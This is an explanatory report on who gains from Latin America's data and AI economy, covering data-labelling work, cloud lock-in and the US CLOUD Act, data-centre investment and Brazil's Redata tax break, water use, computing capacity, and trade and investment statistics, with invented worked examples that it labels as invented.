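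Tubaro and colleagues suggest making the AI firm responsible for working conditions along its whole supply chain, as a French law already does for large multinationals. This avoids having to decide which of five companies employs the worker. But most Latin American data work goes to US clients, and the United States has no general law of this kind, so European rules would cover only part of the work.

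### An opportunity or exploitation

Supporters of data work compare it with the alternatives people have. Allan González, a Venezuelan who labelled street images from 2019, told Botero Castro and colleagues that he could earn in a day what others earned in a month, when the monthly salary was about $30. DignifAI, a company in Colombia that mainly employs Venezuelan migrants, says it pays $2 to $20 an hour, at least 30% above the minimum wage, though without social benefits. Ingrid Hernández, a former teacher who started there as a labeller and became a supervisor, said labellers earned more for four hours a day than in other part-time work.

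The best evidence that such jobs can cause lasting gains comes from Kenya. Williams and colleagues describe a three-year randomised trial in Nairobi in which some people got training and a place in the hiring pool of Sama, a data work company, while others got only training. The first group later had lower unemployment and higher earnings. But Sama manages its workers directly, so the result is weak evidence about open platforms such as Microworkers.

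Critics respond that firms can pay so little because workers' alternatives are so bad. González called the work "a bit like slave labor" because he received nothing if he exceeded a task's time limit. In Brazil, 67.6% of workers whose tasks clients had rejected said they got no explanation. Some Brazilians reviewed violent or pornographic material and complained about the lack of psychological support. Venezuelans earned $3 to $5 per set of selfies for facial recognition and worried about who might use the pictures later. Posada calls the arrangement "platform extractivism" because he argues that it depends on existing inequalities within and between countries.

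Venezuela may also lose skilled labor to this work. Many workers there have degrees in engineering or computing, and Tubaro and colleagues describe a "virtual brain drain" in which these workers use their skills to overcome slow connections and outcompete other workers. This is a loss to the country only if better jobs would otherwise exist, and during Venezuela's crisis they often did not.

A deal can leave both sides better off and still be unfair, which some philosophers call mutually advantageous exploitation. González's experience fits this description, as do those of María and Rogelio, who told Posada they were grateful for the income even though it had become too small to live on. The practical question is whether AI firms would pay more or go elsewhere.

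In the hypothetical chain, the company buys 30,000 judgements at $0.60 each, for $18,000. If the platform credited workers with 50 cents per judgement instead of 25, and nobody else's share changed, the bill would rise to $25,500. A company that needs native speakers would probably pay this, because it is tiny compared with the cost of building a chatbot. A company that wants captchas solved or cars outlined could move the job to another country or automate it. A minimum rate for data work would therefore be more likely to help Brazilians who judge Portuguese than the Venezuelans on the lowest-paid tasks, who need the money most.

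## Public data in foreign clouds, and data centres in the region

Andrés and Lucía deal with foreign technology companies as individuals, and either could stop. Their governments rent servers from the same kind of company, and the records they store there include many that citizens had to provide, such as tax returns, school marks and medical files.

### What a public university hands over

Suppose the public university where Lucía trained has 30,000 students and staff, and moves its email, shared files and student records to a US cloud provider. The provider keeps copies of the data in more than one building, replaces broken disks and installs security updates. Under the contract, the university usually still owns the data and can often choose the country where it is stored.

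Cloud services encrypt files, scrambling them so that only someone with the key can read them. By default the provider creates and holds the key, because its software has to read the files to search them or block spam. The university can keep the key itself, but then some functions stop working, and if its staff lose the key nobody can recover the files.

Some of the university's work ends up in formats that only the provider uses. Staff can copy emails and ordinary documents elsewhere fairly easily, but not programs written for the provider's own database or the settings that determine who may open which file.

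The university also loses skills. The engineers who ran its old mail servers retire or learn the provider's tools, and after a few years nobody on the staff may know how to run one. Baldoni and Di Luna (2025) argue in *Sovereignty in the digital era* that a state loses control when it no longer has its own experts, because it becomes subordinate to its providers and, through them, to the countries where they are based.

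In return, the university probably gets better security than it could afford alone. In 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked the Costa Rican government's poorly protected systems and halted essential functions for months. Baldoni and Di Luna also point to Ukraine, where US cloud companies helped to protect government data during the war with Russia. They think it would be uneconomic for public bodies to build their own cloud services on this scale, and note that even the US military rents them.

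### Why the university is unlikely to leave

In this invented example, the university pays its provider $300,000 a year, and a rival offers the same service for $240,000.

| Cost of moving to the rival | Amount |
|---|---|
| Copying out 400 terabytes at 5 cents per gigabyte | $20,000 |
| Rewriting 12 programs that use the provider's own database | $300,000 |
| Paying the rival for six months before the old service ends | $120,000 |
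| Retraining staff and helping users | $60,000 |
| Total | $500,000 |

Moving would save the university $60,000 a year, so recovering the cost would take more than eight years. Economists call this lock-in, and it means that if the university plans five years ahead, its provider could raise the annual bill to about $340,000, 42% more than the rival charges, before moving became worthwhile.

Copying the data is the smallest part of the university's cost of switching providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have waived that charge since 2024 for customers who leave completely, but this saves the university very little. Rewriting its programs costs 15 times as much, and the university could have avoided most of that expense only by writing them from the start for a database that several providers offer.

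A free service can lock in its users as well. Google used to give universities unlimited free storage, but in 2021 it announced a limit of 100 terabytes per institution on the free plan. For a university with 30,000 users, that is about 3.3 gigabytes each. The university could then pay, delete files or move everything at short notice.

Baldoni and Di Luna recommend that countries use several providers, partly because of incidents like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled more than 8 million computers running Microsoft software. This is sound advice for a national government, but a single university would have to pay for the skills to run two providers' systems.

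### How a US court order reaches a server abroad

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Congress passed it after a dispute that began in 2013, when US prosecutors in a drug investigation demanded emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Microsoft refused, arguing that a US warrant did not reach Irish servers. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the new law had settled the question in the prosecutors' favour.

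Suppose investigators in Miami suspect a finance officer at Lucía's university of laundering money. They persuade a US judge that the officer's emails probably contain evidence of a crime, and the judge issues a warrant. The investigators serve it on the provider's US headquarters, and the provider's staff copy the mailbox over the network from a data centre in Santiago. No Colombian or Chilean judge takes part, and according to Baldoni and Di Luna, the US authorities need not tell the government of the country whose data they take.

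Storing the emails in Bogotá would not change any of these steps, because the law depends on who controls the data. Hiring a Chinese provider would mostly replace one foreign government's access with another's. Since China revised its counterespionage law in 2023, Chinese cloud companies have had to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies on request.

Under the Act, investigators need a specific criminal case and the provider can challenge the order in court, so US officials cannot use it to browse a foreign ministry's files. US intelligence agencies have separate powers to demand foreigners' data from American companies, and these probably matter more to a foreign ministry than a warrant in a fraud case. The Act's text shows what US authorities can obtain, but not how often they take records from Latin American public bodies.

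Latin American governments want similar powers. Without them, a judge in Recife investigating a kidnapping would have to request a suspect's messages from the US government under a treaty, and could wait months. In 2023 Brazil's Supreme Court held that Brazilian authorities may demand data directly from technology companies that keep it abroad. But Brazil has less leverage than the United States, because US companies hold far more of Brazil's public data than Brazilian companies hold of US public data.

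Encryption protects data better than location does. If the university holds the only key, the provider can comply with the warrant only by handing over scrambled text, and the CLOUD Act does not oblige it to break the encryption. Baldoni and Di Luna accept that encryption lets customers manage the risk of a provider reading their data, but they consider the risk of the provider cutting off the service much harder to reduce.

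### A state-run cloud on foreign technology

One common proposal, called a "sovereign cloud", is to put a state-owned IT company between ministries and foreign providers. The level of protection depends on what the state company runs itself.

| Arrangement | A US order for the data | The foreign supplier ends the service |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry rents directly from a US provider | Provider can hand over readable files unless the ministry holds the keys | Service stops |
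| A state company resells the US provider's service | The same, since the files are still on the provider's machines | Service stops |
| A state company runs the provider's software on its own machines and keeps the keys | Provider normally has nothing to hand over, unless it has remote access | Service continues for a while, without updates |
| A state company runs open-source software on its own machines | No US provider to order | Service continues, but the state needs its own engineers and imported chips |

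Reselling can still get ministries better prices and exit terms, because one company buys for all of them, but it gives them no more legal protection than renting directly. The third arrangement protects secrecy much better than continuity of service. As an example of a supplier refusing service, Baldoni and Di Luna cite Elon Musk, who declined to extend his Starlink satellite network's coverage to support a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea.

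The fourth arrangement gives a government the most control and costs the most. A ministry could combine arrangements by keeping court files and medical records on machines that a state company controls, and renting ordinary cloud services for public websites, where a US warrant would reveal nothing secret.

### Who owns the region's data centres

Many governments also want more data centres on their own territory. The United Nations Development Programme's *Data in the Clouds, Centers on the Ground* (2025) counts almost 10,000 data centres in the world, of which 4.8% are in Latin America and the Caribbean. The region has about 0.4% of the largest centres, which serve the leading technology companies. In April 2025 it had two, both in Brazil. Most of the region's centres are private, and US investment groups back them.

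Capacity, the electricity a data centre can supply to its machines, is a more useful measure than the number of buildings. The region has about 1,450 megawatts, according to LatinAmerican Post's *Latin America's Data Center Gold Rush Tests Water, Power, Sovereignty* (2026), and Northern Virginia alone has about 4,900. Even running at full capacity all year, the region's data centres would use 12.7 terawatt-hours, roughly 1% of its electricity. Any strain on power supplies is therefore likely to be local, around the few cities where companies cluster.

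Data-centre capacity in Latin America grew by 41.3% in the year to early 2026, according to figures from the property company CBRE reported in TeleSemana's *América Latina lidera el emplazamiento global de data centers* (2026). That growth rate doesn't prove TeleSemana's conclusion that Latin America added more capacity than any other region. Growth of 41.3% from 1,450 megawatts would add about 600 megawatts, and Northern Virginia would add as much by growing 12%.

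CBRE expects a shortage of land and electricity in established markets to push investment towards Latin America. In Northern Virginia, one of those markets, only 0.3% of data centre space was vacant. Much of the new demand in Latin America may therefore come from foreign companies that cannot find space elsewhere. This would benefit the region's builders and power companies, but it is unclear whether local firms will get computing power.

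Investment figures are hard to compare. In Chile, Microsoft has promised $3.3 billion over three years, or $1.1 billion a year, and Amazon $4 billion over 15 years, or about $267 million a year. LatinAmerican Post puts annual investment in the region at $5 billion in 2023. UNDP gives a similar figure, $5–6 billion, but for the value of the whole market, and reports investment of just over $2 billion in 2024.

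### Where the money from a data centre goes

Suppose a US company builds a 100-megawatt data centre in Brazil, and its customers, most of them abroad, pay it $250 million a year. These figures are invented, but their proportions are realistic enough to show why a large investment can leave little in the host country.

| Use of the $250 million | Amount a year | Mostly stays in Brazil? |
|---|---|---|
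| Imported chips and other equipment, replaced every five years | $140 million | No |
| Electricity | $42 million | Yes |
| Buildings, spread over 15 years | $20 million | Yes |
| Wages for 130 permanent staff | $4 million | Yes |
| Owner's profit before tax | $44 million | Only the tax |

At Brazil's usual corporate tax rate of 34%, the owner pays $15 million. Brazilian workers, companies and the state together receive about $81 million, or 32% of the total. More than half of that $81 million goes to electricity companies. Permanent jobs account for less than 2% of what customers pay, although construction employs many more people for a year or two.

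The data centre has given Brazil no control over the data stored there. Its owner decides which customers to serve, and US authorities can use the CLOUD Act to demand the files. Brazil also gains less than $81 million, because some of the electricity and labour would otherwise have been used elsewhere.

Hosting still has advantages that this sum leaves out. Local customers get faster service, and a hospital that must keep its records in the country has somewhere to put them. UNDP adds that local storage can help a country enforce its privacy law. This is partly right, because inspectors can visit a building in São Paulo and a Brazilian judge can seize machines there. But local storage does not remove a US judge's authority over the data.

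### Brazil's tax break for data centres

Brazil is subsidising data centres through a special tax scheme called Redata, which the Senate passed on 1 September 2026 and which became Law 15.504 on 16 September. Companies that join pay no import duty, tax on industrial products or federal social contributions (PIS/Cofins) on equipment, according to Senado Notícias' *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). These taxes are suspended for five years, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Senado aprova incentivos fiscais para data centers no Brasil* (2026).

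Startupi's *Redata* (2026) reports that the estimate accompanying the bill was R$5.2 billion (roughly US$1 billion) in lost revenue in 2026 and more than R$7 billion over the first years. The 2026 figure now looks too high because the law appeared with only three and a half months of the year left.

Companies must give something in return for the tax break and face penalties if they don't, according to Senado Notícias' *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (2026). An earlier version, a provisional measure of September 2025, required them to offer at least 10% of their capacity to the Brazilian market, spend 2% of the value of their equipment purchases on research in Brazil, and use renewable power. The Senate kept the obligations that deputies had negotiated, according to Queiroz's *Senado aprova Redata sem mudanças de mérito* (2026), but Startupi notes that the final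 rules are up to the executive. If those rules keep the 10% share, a company could sell up to 90% of its capacity abroad and still get the full tax break.

Supporters argue that Brazil has a rare opportunity. Specialists told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that demand for AI, better digital infrastructure and a large share of renewable electricity could make the country one of the region's main data centre hubs (*Brasil busca convertirse en potencia regional de centros de datos*, 2026). Supporters consider exporting computing power better than exporting crude oil or soybeans because it turns Brazilian wind and sunshine into a service that sells for much more. Taxes on imported equipment are an obstacle because, as the table above suggests, equipment is by far the largest cost.

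Opponents reply that the state is giving up revenue so that foreign companies can use Brazilian land and power. An opinion article in openDemocracy, *South America's sovereignty is being lost in Big Tech's clouds* (2025), argues that little remained of the goal of digital sovereignty less than a year after Brazil adopted its 2024 AI plan, which had promised public data centres.

This dispute is mostly about what companies would have done without the tax break. Suppose the usual taxes on the invented data centre came to $28 million a year, or 20% of its spending on equipment. They would cut the owner's profit to $16 million and the tax on that profit to about $5 million, so the state would collect about $33 million in total. With the tax break, it collects $15 million.

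If the company would have come anyway, Brazil loses $18 million a year by subsidising it. If the company would have gone to Chile, Brazil gains $15 million. On average, the subsidy breaks even when the chance that the company would have come anyway is about 45%. Brazil's market is the largest in the region, so some companies would certainly have built there to serve Brazilian customers, and subsidising them achieves little. The case for Redata is much stronger for centres that serve foreign customers and could be built anywhere, but those centres do the least for Brazilian access to computing.

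### Water in Cerrillos

Chile has 33 working data centres and another 34 seeking approval, and officials think the industry could triple within five years. The country's most disputed project is a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, a municipality in Greater Santiago, above groundwater that supplies nearby neighbourhoods.

Google first asked to extract at least 169 litres of water a second, about as much as 18,000 homes use, Tania Rodríguez of the Movement for Water and Territory told the news agency EFE in an interview that LatinAmerican Post cites. That is 14.6 million litres a day, or about 810 litres for each home, so the numbers are consistent. But companies usually ask for the right to take as much as they might need on the hottest days, so average use would probably have been lower.

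In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed Google's environmental permit and told the company to take account of the effect of climate change on the aquifer. Google then halted the data centre project, and later returned with a design that would not use water for cooling. In June 2026 the site was still an empty 23-hectare lot.

Rodríguez called the outcome "David against Goliath". The change delayed Google by years, and it shows that the company had another way to cool the building from the beginning. But air cooling normally takes more electricity than evaporative cooling, so the new design uses less water from the aquifer and more power from the grid. That is probably a good exchange in Chile, which has plentiful solar power and a long drought, but it might not be in a rainy country that burns gas for electricity.

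Not every data centre needs so much water. UNDP estimates that a fairly small one uses up to 25.5 million litres a year, but wrongly equates this with the annual use of 300,000 people. That would be 85 litres per person per year, which is closer to what one person uses in a day. At that daily rate, the centre uses as much water as about 800 people. Google's request in Cerrillos was about 200 times larger, so water use depends heavily on a centre's size and cooling system.

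Critics such as the researcher Paz Peña object to the whole bargain. She told EFE that data centres come for "cheap energy, water, and land". Neither the court's decision, which concerned an aquifer, nor Google's new design addressed that objection. The decision also did not change who owns the data centre, who uses it or who may read the files.

### What Brazil's 92% measures

Brazil's share of the region's infrastructure varies widely by measure. It has 37% of the data centres, by UNDP's figures, and 49% of their capacity, according to *Brasil domina 49% do mercado de data centers na América Latina* (Sestrem, 2026). The 2026 edition of ILIA reports that it has 92% of the processing capacity and 87.7% of the GPUs, the specialised chips used for most AI work.

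The index's 2025 method explains why the last two figures are so much higher. Soto and colleagues list supercomputers, mainly using data from two Latin American academic computing networks, and add up their theoretical peak speeds in teraflops (trillions of calculations a second). The list includes no data centres belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so it omits the computing power that most companies in the region rent. It is unclear from the published headline figures for 2026 whether that edition added commercial clouds.

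Brazil's total in the 2025 list is about 121,000 teraflops. Six machines at Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, account for about 93,000 of these, or 77%, and university students cannot simply use them to train a language model. The remaining Brazilian machines total about 28,000 teraflops, still more than any other country in the region has.

Adjusting for population changes the picture further. The table divides the GPU capacity in the 2025 list by the number of inhabitants.

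| Country | GPU teraflops per million people |
|---|---|
| Brazil | At least 283 |
| Costa Rica | About 135 |
| Uruguay | About 135 |
| Colombia | 87 |
| Brazil without Petrobras | 49 |

The first figure is a minimum because the list gives no GPU speed for three of the Petrobras machines. Without Petrobras, Brazil has less GPU capacity per person than Colombia. Brazil's lead is therefore largely due to one oil company, and the concentration of capacity within Brazil is as striking as the concentration between countries.

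Some of the index's published comparisons are also wrong. ILIA's *Enabling Factors* gives Argentina 8,582 teraflops and Mexico 7,235, and puts Brazil at more than 90% of the regional total. Brazil's share would be 88% if only those three countries were counted, and including the other machines in the list lowers it to about 83%. ILIA's website puts Brazil's capacity at 17 times that of the lowest country, but that is its ratio to Mexico, which ranks third. More than half of the countries have no high-performance computing.

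Reports on the 2026 edition disagree about the gap with richer countries. TeleSemana's coverage of the launch says Germany has 29 times Brazil's capacity. Canal-AR reports that the index's five comparison countries from other regions, including Germany, average about 29 times more GPUs per million people than the region. Brazil has two and a half times as many people as Germany, so if Germany had 29 times as many GPUs per person, it would have only about 11 times as many in total. Canal-AR's version is more precise and probably right, but Germany has far more capacity than Brazil in either case.

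Neither country has nearly as much computing power as the leading AI companies. Brazil's total of 121,000 teraflops equals about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, going by the speeds in Soto and colleagues' list. In 2024 the US company xAI built a single cluster with 100,000 H100s.

How much this matters depends on the task. At the launch of the 2026 index, the telecommunications economist Raúl Katz said that the region has enough infrastructure to run the AI services it is likely to use until about the end of the decade. Running a finished model for Lucía's bank takes a modest number of chips, which can be in several places and serve other customers at night. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together in one place for weeks. If Katz is right, more data centres for everyday AI use will do little to ease the region's shortage of machines that its own researchers can use for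 training.

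## Who earns money from the region's data

Colombia's trade statistics record what Lucía's bank pays for a US model but leave out the questions she provides for free. Estimates of what the region's data earns therefore rely on figures that cover more than data.

### Why trade statistics show no price for data

Lucía and the chatbot company are bartering, and statisticians sometimes price exchanges that involve no money. National accounts, for example, include the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants, which can be estimated from the rents of similar homes. Lucía's chats have no comparable market price, so different methods would give very different prices.

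| Way to price a year of Lucía's chats | Result |
|---|---|
| What a data broker would charge for similar records | $0.50 |
| What it costs the company to answer her | $6 |
| What the company earns from her | $15 |
| What she would want in return for giving up the chatbot | $120 |

Even an agreed price would not show whether Colombia got a good deal, because the accounts record barter as both an export and an import. At $15 per user, 10 million users would add $150 million to Colombia's exports of data and $150 million to its imports of chatbot services, leaving the trade balance unchanged.

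A policy brief for T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, describes other obstacles. Some platforms earn money from advertising and charge no fee for connecting people, while others build user databases and can sell access to them. Statisticians have no standard way to define what platforms do or where they do it. Brazil measures online sales within the country from electronic invoices, which works because every sale should produce one, but Lucía's chats don't produce invoices.

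Recent changes to international rules do not fill this gap. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the rules countries follow to measure their economies, treats data as an asset and values it mainly by the cost of producing it. The asset belongs to whoever records and organises the data, so Lucía's chats would add to the chatbot company's assets but still not count as a Colombian export.

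Paid data work is easier to classify. *Digital Trade in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026), a joint report by the Inter-American Development Bank, the World Trade Organization and the World Bank, includes labelling among the services that AI firms buy across borders. In principle, what Andrés earns in Maracaibo is therefore Venezuelan export income.

The usual substitutes for a price each capture part of the picture.

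| Measure | Latest figure for the region | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in digitally delivered services | Exports $87.7 billion, imports $130.7 billion (2024) | Payments for services sent over networks, including insurance and consulting | Free services and the data exchanged for them |
| Advertising and cloud revenue | No separate total from the largest companies | What foreign companies earn from local customers | How much of the income depends on data |
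| Digital companies' share of corporate value | 10% | What investors think the region's digital companies are worth | Foreign platforms' business in the region |
| Share of world AI investment | 1.12% or 1.6%, against 6.3–6.6% of output | Money going into AI | Any flow of data |

### Trade in digital services

For at least two decades, the region has bought more digitally delivered services from abroad than it has sold. These are services provided to foreign customers over a computer network, such as cloud storage, engineering advice or a chatbot subscription.

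| Year | Exports ($ billion) | Imports ($ billion) | Deficit ($ billion) | Exports as a share of imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 9.0 | 67% |
| 2010 | 37.6 | 52.9 | 15.3 | 71% |
| 2015 | 50.4 | 74.4 | 24.0 | 68% |
| 2020 | 55.2 | 86.3 | 31.1 | 64% |
| 2024 | 87.7 | 130.7 | 43.0 | 67% |

The region's deficit grew almost fivefold in dollars, but exports still equal two thirds of imports, as they did in 2005. If the growth of data collection since then had steadily weakened the region's position, this share should have fallen. The region has not caught up either. Brazil ($15.3 billion) and Mexico ($14 billion) account for more than two thirds of the total deficit.

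Much of this trade has little to do with data. Business services such as consulting and research make up 55% of the region's exports, according to the IDB, WTO and World Bank. Computer services make up 18%, or about $16 billion, up from 4% in 2005. Six other categories, including charges for the use of intellectual property, make up the remaining 27%. The three organisations do not break down the region's imports in the same way, but they say Central American countries mainly buy insurance, pension and financial services. Even a full figure for intellectual property would not isolate data, because it would combine software licences with drug patents and fast-food franchises.

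The region also imports few digital services for the size of its economy. In 2024 it bought about 2.7% of the $4.78 trillion in digital services exported worldwide, while producing 6.6% of the world's output. Heavy trade among European countries inflates the world total, but these figures are not evidence that the region is unusually dependent on foreign digital services.

Only six countries in the region had a surplus in 2024. Costa Rica's was $5.1 billion, and its exports of these services had grown almost twentyfold since 2005, to 9% of its output. Foreign companies produced much of these exports. Amazon alone employed more than 15,000 people there in 2021, in human resources, customer service and cloud operations. Costa Rica earns wages and taxes from this work, but the profit goes to Amazon's shareholders.

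Such jobs may not last. *The AI revolution is leaving Latin America behind*, by the Miami Herald columnist Oppenheimer, reports that Luis von Ahn, the Guatemalan-born founder of the language app Duolingo, expects call centres to disappear within five years. Costa Rica's employers do more than answer calls, but the country's surplus depends on office work for foreign companies, which makes it vulnerable to software that can do the same work.

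### Advertising and cloud revenue

Foreign companies' advertising income from the region would be the closest measure of what its personal data earns, but the largest ad sellers don't publish it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, combines Latin America and Canada in one revenue figure, which was about $20 billion in 2024, or 6% of its total. Meta puts Latin America in a "Rest of World" group with Africa and the Middle East. Amazon and Microsoft, the largest cloud providers, give no figure for the region.

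Trade statistics record only some of this money. Suppose the shop chain in Recife pays Google's Brazilian subsidiary $100 for advertisements. The subsidiary spends $15 on salaries and offices in Brazil, pays its parent company $75 for the technology, and later sends the remaining $10 abroad as profit. Brazil's accounts record the $75 as an imported service and the $10 as income on a foreign investment. Neither entry shows that the money came from advertising. The figures in this example are invented, but real companies have some freedom to choose how they divide the money, and they often do so with tax in mind.

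Advertising revenue also overstates what the data is worth. If Lucía searches for school bags, Google can show her an advertisement for them without knowing anything else about her. Her past searches may make the advertisement more effective, but Google also needs software, data centres and a sales force to show it to her. The data is therefore worth at most the advertising revenue, and probably much less.

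### The value of digital companies

According to ECLAC's *Digital Development Observatory*, the digital sector accounts for 10% of the market value of the region's companies. ECLAC compares this with the 23% of the world's most valuable companies that are digital. The first percentage measures value and the second counts companies, so they do not establish that the region's digital sector is less than half the normal size.

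Digital companies' share of a list can be much larger by value than by number. If two companies on a list of ten are digital and worth $900 billion each, and the other eight are worth $100 billion each, digital companies make up 20% of the list but 69% of its value. The largest companies in the world are mostly technology companies, so a proper comparison would probably show a wider gap than 10% against 23%.

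It is hard to tell from this measure where the data came from. Google's business in Brazil adds to the value of Alphabet's shares in New York, while a Brazilian telephone company adds to the region's 10% even if it does little with its customers' data.

### AI investment compared with economic output

The region's share of AI investment is about a quarter of its share of output by one estimate and about a sixth by another. Oppenheimer, citing a study that ECLAC commissioned, gives 1.6% of investment and 6.3% of output. Soto and colleagues give 1.12% and 6.6% in the 2025 edition of ILIA.

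| Share of AI investment | Share of output | Ratio | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6.3% | 0.25 | About 4 times too low |
| 1.12% | 6.6% | 0.17 | About 6 times too low |
| 1.6% | 6.6% | 0.24 | About 4 times too low |
| 1.12% | 6.3% | 0.18 | Between 5 and 6 times too low |

Swapping the output figures in the last two rows changes very little, so nearly all the disagreement is about investment. Both versions appear in the 2025 index, where ECLAC's foreword gives "four times" and the introduction by Chile's CENIA gives "six times".

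The 1.6% and 1.12% figures probably measure different things. ECLAC's *Overcoming Development Traps in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) treats spending on AI in 2023 separately from the funding of AI companies, and the 1.6% appears to be the region's share of spending. CENIA writes that the region "receives" 1.12% of investment, which suggests money going into its companies and projects. If Lucía's bank spends $100,000 on a US model, the region's AI spending rises, but no Latin American AI company receives anything. A government could therefore raise the region's share of AI spending, and widen the trade deficit, by encouraging companies to buy more foreign AI.

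AI spending was $78 billion for the United States, $61 billion for Asia, $22 billion for Europe, $3.6 billion for the Middle East and Africa, and $2.6 billion for Latin America, or 1.6% of the total. To match its 6.3% share of world output, Latin America would have had to spend about $10.5 billion. Companies have increased AI spending enormously since, so the shares are more useful than the amounts.

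Comparing Latin America's share of the spending with its share of world output sets a demanding standard, because the United States, with 47% of the spending and about 26% of output, pulls up the world average. Among the other countries, Latin America had 2.9% of the spending and roughly 8.5% of the output, a ratio of about a third, compared with a quarter when the United States is included. The region still spent too little by this standard, but a good part of the gap is due to unusually high spending in the United States.

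The two ratios show that companies, investors and governments put little money into AI in the region, which could hold back its AI industry even if no data left. They don't measure anything about the region's data. If Colombia blocked every foreign chatbot, its data exports would fall sharply, but its share of AI investment would stay the same or drop.

### What users gain

Lucía pays nothing for the chatbot, so the accounts record neither her benefit nor her data. Economists usually estimate such benefits by asking people how much money they would want for giving up a service for a month, and sometimes by paying some of them to do it. People tend to name far larger sums than the company earns from them.

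Most of the studies of consumers' gains that the IDB, WTO and World Bank cite are about online shopping in countries such as the United States and Japan. One estimates that online shopping was worth about 1% of consumption to Americans in 2017. These results don't carry over easily to free services in Bogotá. A teacher on a Colombian salary might give up a chatbot for less money than a teacher in Ohio who also uses it every day, because the same sum buys more in Colombia.

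A rough estimate suggests that Latin American users gain more from Alphabet's services than the company earns from them. The region has about 530 million internet users, so even if all $20 billion of Alphabet's revenue came from Latin America, the company would earn about $3 a month from each. The average user would probably want more than that to give up Google's search, maps and videos together. But Alphabet receives money, while Lucía cannot pay rent with the convenience of a free map, and her government cannot tax it.

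### What exporters gain

Digital services also help companies in the region earn money abroad. The Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer uses Amazon's cloud, and the software company Globant, based in Buenos Aires, employs 23,000 people, mostly in the region. Research on individual companies has found that those importing digital services export more and better products, though this may be partly because more productive companies are more likely to buy such services.

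Some estimates of how much digital services exports raise incomes are hard to believe. IDB, WTO and World Bank cite a study in which a 1% rise in these exports is associated with a 0.78% rise in income per person in emerging countries and a 0.34% rise in developing ones. The region's digital services exports grew by about 6% a year between 2015 and 2024, which would imply growth in income per person of 2% to 5% a year from these exports alone, but the region's whole economy grew by about 1% a year. The association probably arises because growing countries export more of everything.

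The largest figure comes from *The Digital Sprinters* (2022), an AlphaBeta study that Google paid for. It estimates that digital technologies added $34 billion to the exports of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay in 2021, equal to 0.8% of their combined output. It attributes $7.2 billion to international digital advertising and 13% of the $34 billion total, about $4.4 billion, to Google's products. AlphaBeta belongs to Access Partnership, a consultancy that shapes policy on behalf of technology companies.

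The estimate may be a reasonable measure of sales that involved digital tools, but it is weaker evidence of how much the tools added, because some exporters would have found their foreign customers anyway. Part of exporters' extra revenue also goes back to the platform to pay for advertising. If a coffee company in Medellín spends $20,000 on advertisements and sells $100,000 more coffee abroad, Colombia gains at most $80,000, before subtracting the cost of growing the coffee.

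AlphaBeta also projects a rise to $140 billion by 2030 and calls this estimate conservative. Reaching it would require growth of about 17% a year, nearly twice the 9% average for the region's digital services exports since 2005.

### How many companies use AI

Large companies in the region are better placed than smaller ones to benefit from AI because a larger share of them use it. In the 2026 edition of ILIA, 27.6% of large companies had adopted AI, compared with 12.8% of medium-sized companies and 6.8% of small ones, according to TeleSemana. Uruguay had the highest adoption rate in all three groups.

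A study by Meta and the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, found that 47% of organisations in the region use some type of AI, according to Inversor Latam's *La IA continúa ganando espacio en las empresas latinoamericanas* (2026). ILIA's figures imply a far lower average, because most companies are small. If 5% of companies were large, 15% medium-sized and 80% small, about 9% would use AI. Even if all of them were large, only 27.6% would.

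The Linux Foundation and Meta may have counted any use of AI, such as one employee using a free chatbot, or surveyed organisations already interested in technology. Meta also develops AI models and benefits from the impression that everyone is adopting them. Brazil's business survey found that 13% of companies used AI in 2023, mostly to automate routine office work, which fits ILIA's findings better.

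ILIA also has links to technology companies. The European Union financed the 2025 edition, but Soto and colleagues thank Google and Amazon's cloud division as "key allies" who enriched its content, and the publication includes favourable case studies of both companies' products. Nothing suggests that either company influenced the scores, but the connection is relevant to the introduction's warning that the region's debates about regulation may hold back technology.

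### How much of the gap comes from data leaving

Europeans use the same American search engines, social networks and chatbots as Latin Americans, so Europe exports data in a similar pattern. If losing data were the main cause of low AI spending, the two regions should have similar AI spending relative to the size of their economies. The table divides each economy's 2023 spending by its approximate share of world output.

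| | AI spending ($ billion) | Share of world output | Spending per 1% of world output ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78 | About 26% | 3.0 |
| Europe | 22 | Roughly 25% | 0.9 |
| Latin America | 2.6 | 6.3% | 0.4 |

Europe spent about twice as much as Latin America relative to the size of its economy. Both regions export data, so data exports cannot explain that difference. They could help explain why both regions trail the United States, but so could many other US advantages, such as deeper capital markets and the headquarters of the companies that build the models.

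Access to data doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to using AI in Latin America. Banks, insurers and supermarkets keep detailed records of their customers, and nobody abroad has taken those records away, yet almost three quarters of the region's large companies don't use AI.

Raúl Katz, who co-wrote the ECLAC study, told Oppenheimer that companies' capacity to adopt technology holds the region back more than infrastructure does. More than 95% of the region's companies are small or medium-sized, and most lack the money or staff to adopt new technology. About 22% of adults over 25 in Brazil and Mexico have a degree, compared with 52% in the United States. Soto and colleagues report that the region has fallen further behind the world average in AI talent since 2022. Although 85% of the region's countries have a national AI strategy, only Brazil and Colombia have budgets for theirs, according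 to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026).

Brazil leads Latin America in research and development spending, but it spends only 1.19% of its output this way, compared with an average of about 2.7% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Closing that gap would cost Brazil roughly $33 billion a year.

Payment for data would raise far less. Suppose foreign companies earn $40 billion a year in the region from advertising, cloud services and AI, and a fifth of that depends on local data. If governments collected half of that fifth through direct payments or a digital services tax, the region would receive $4 billion a year, or about 0.06% of its output. These assumptions are invented and fairly generous. The money would help, but it is about an eighth of what Brazil alone would need for research.

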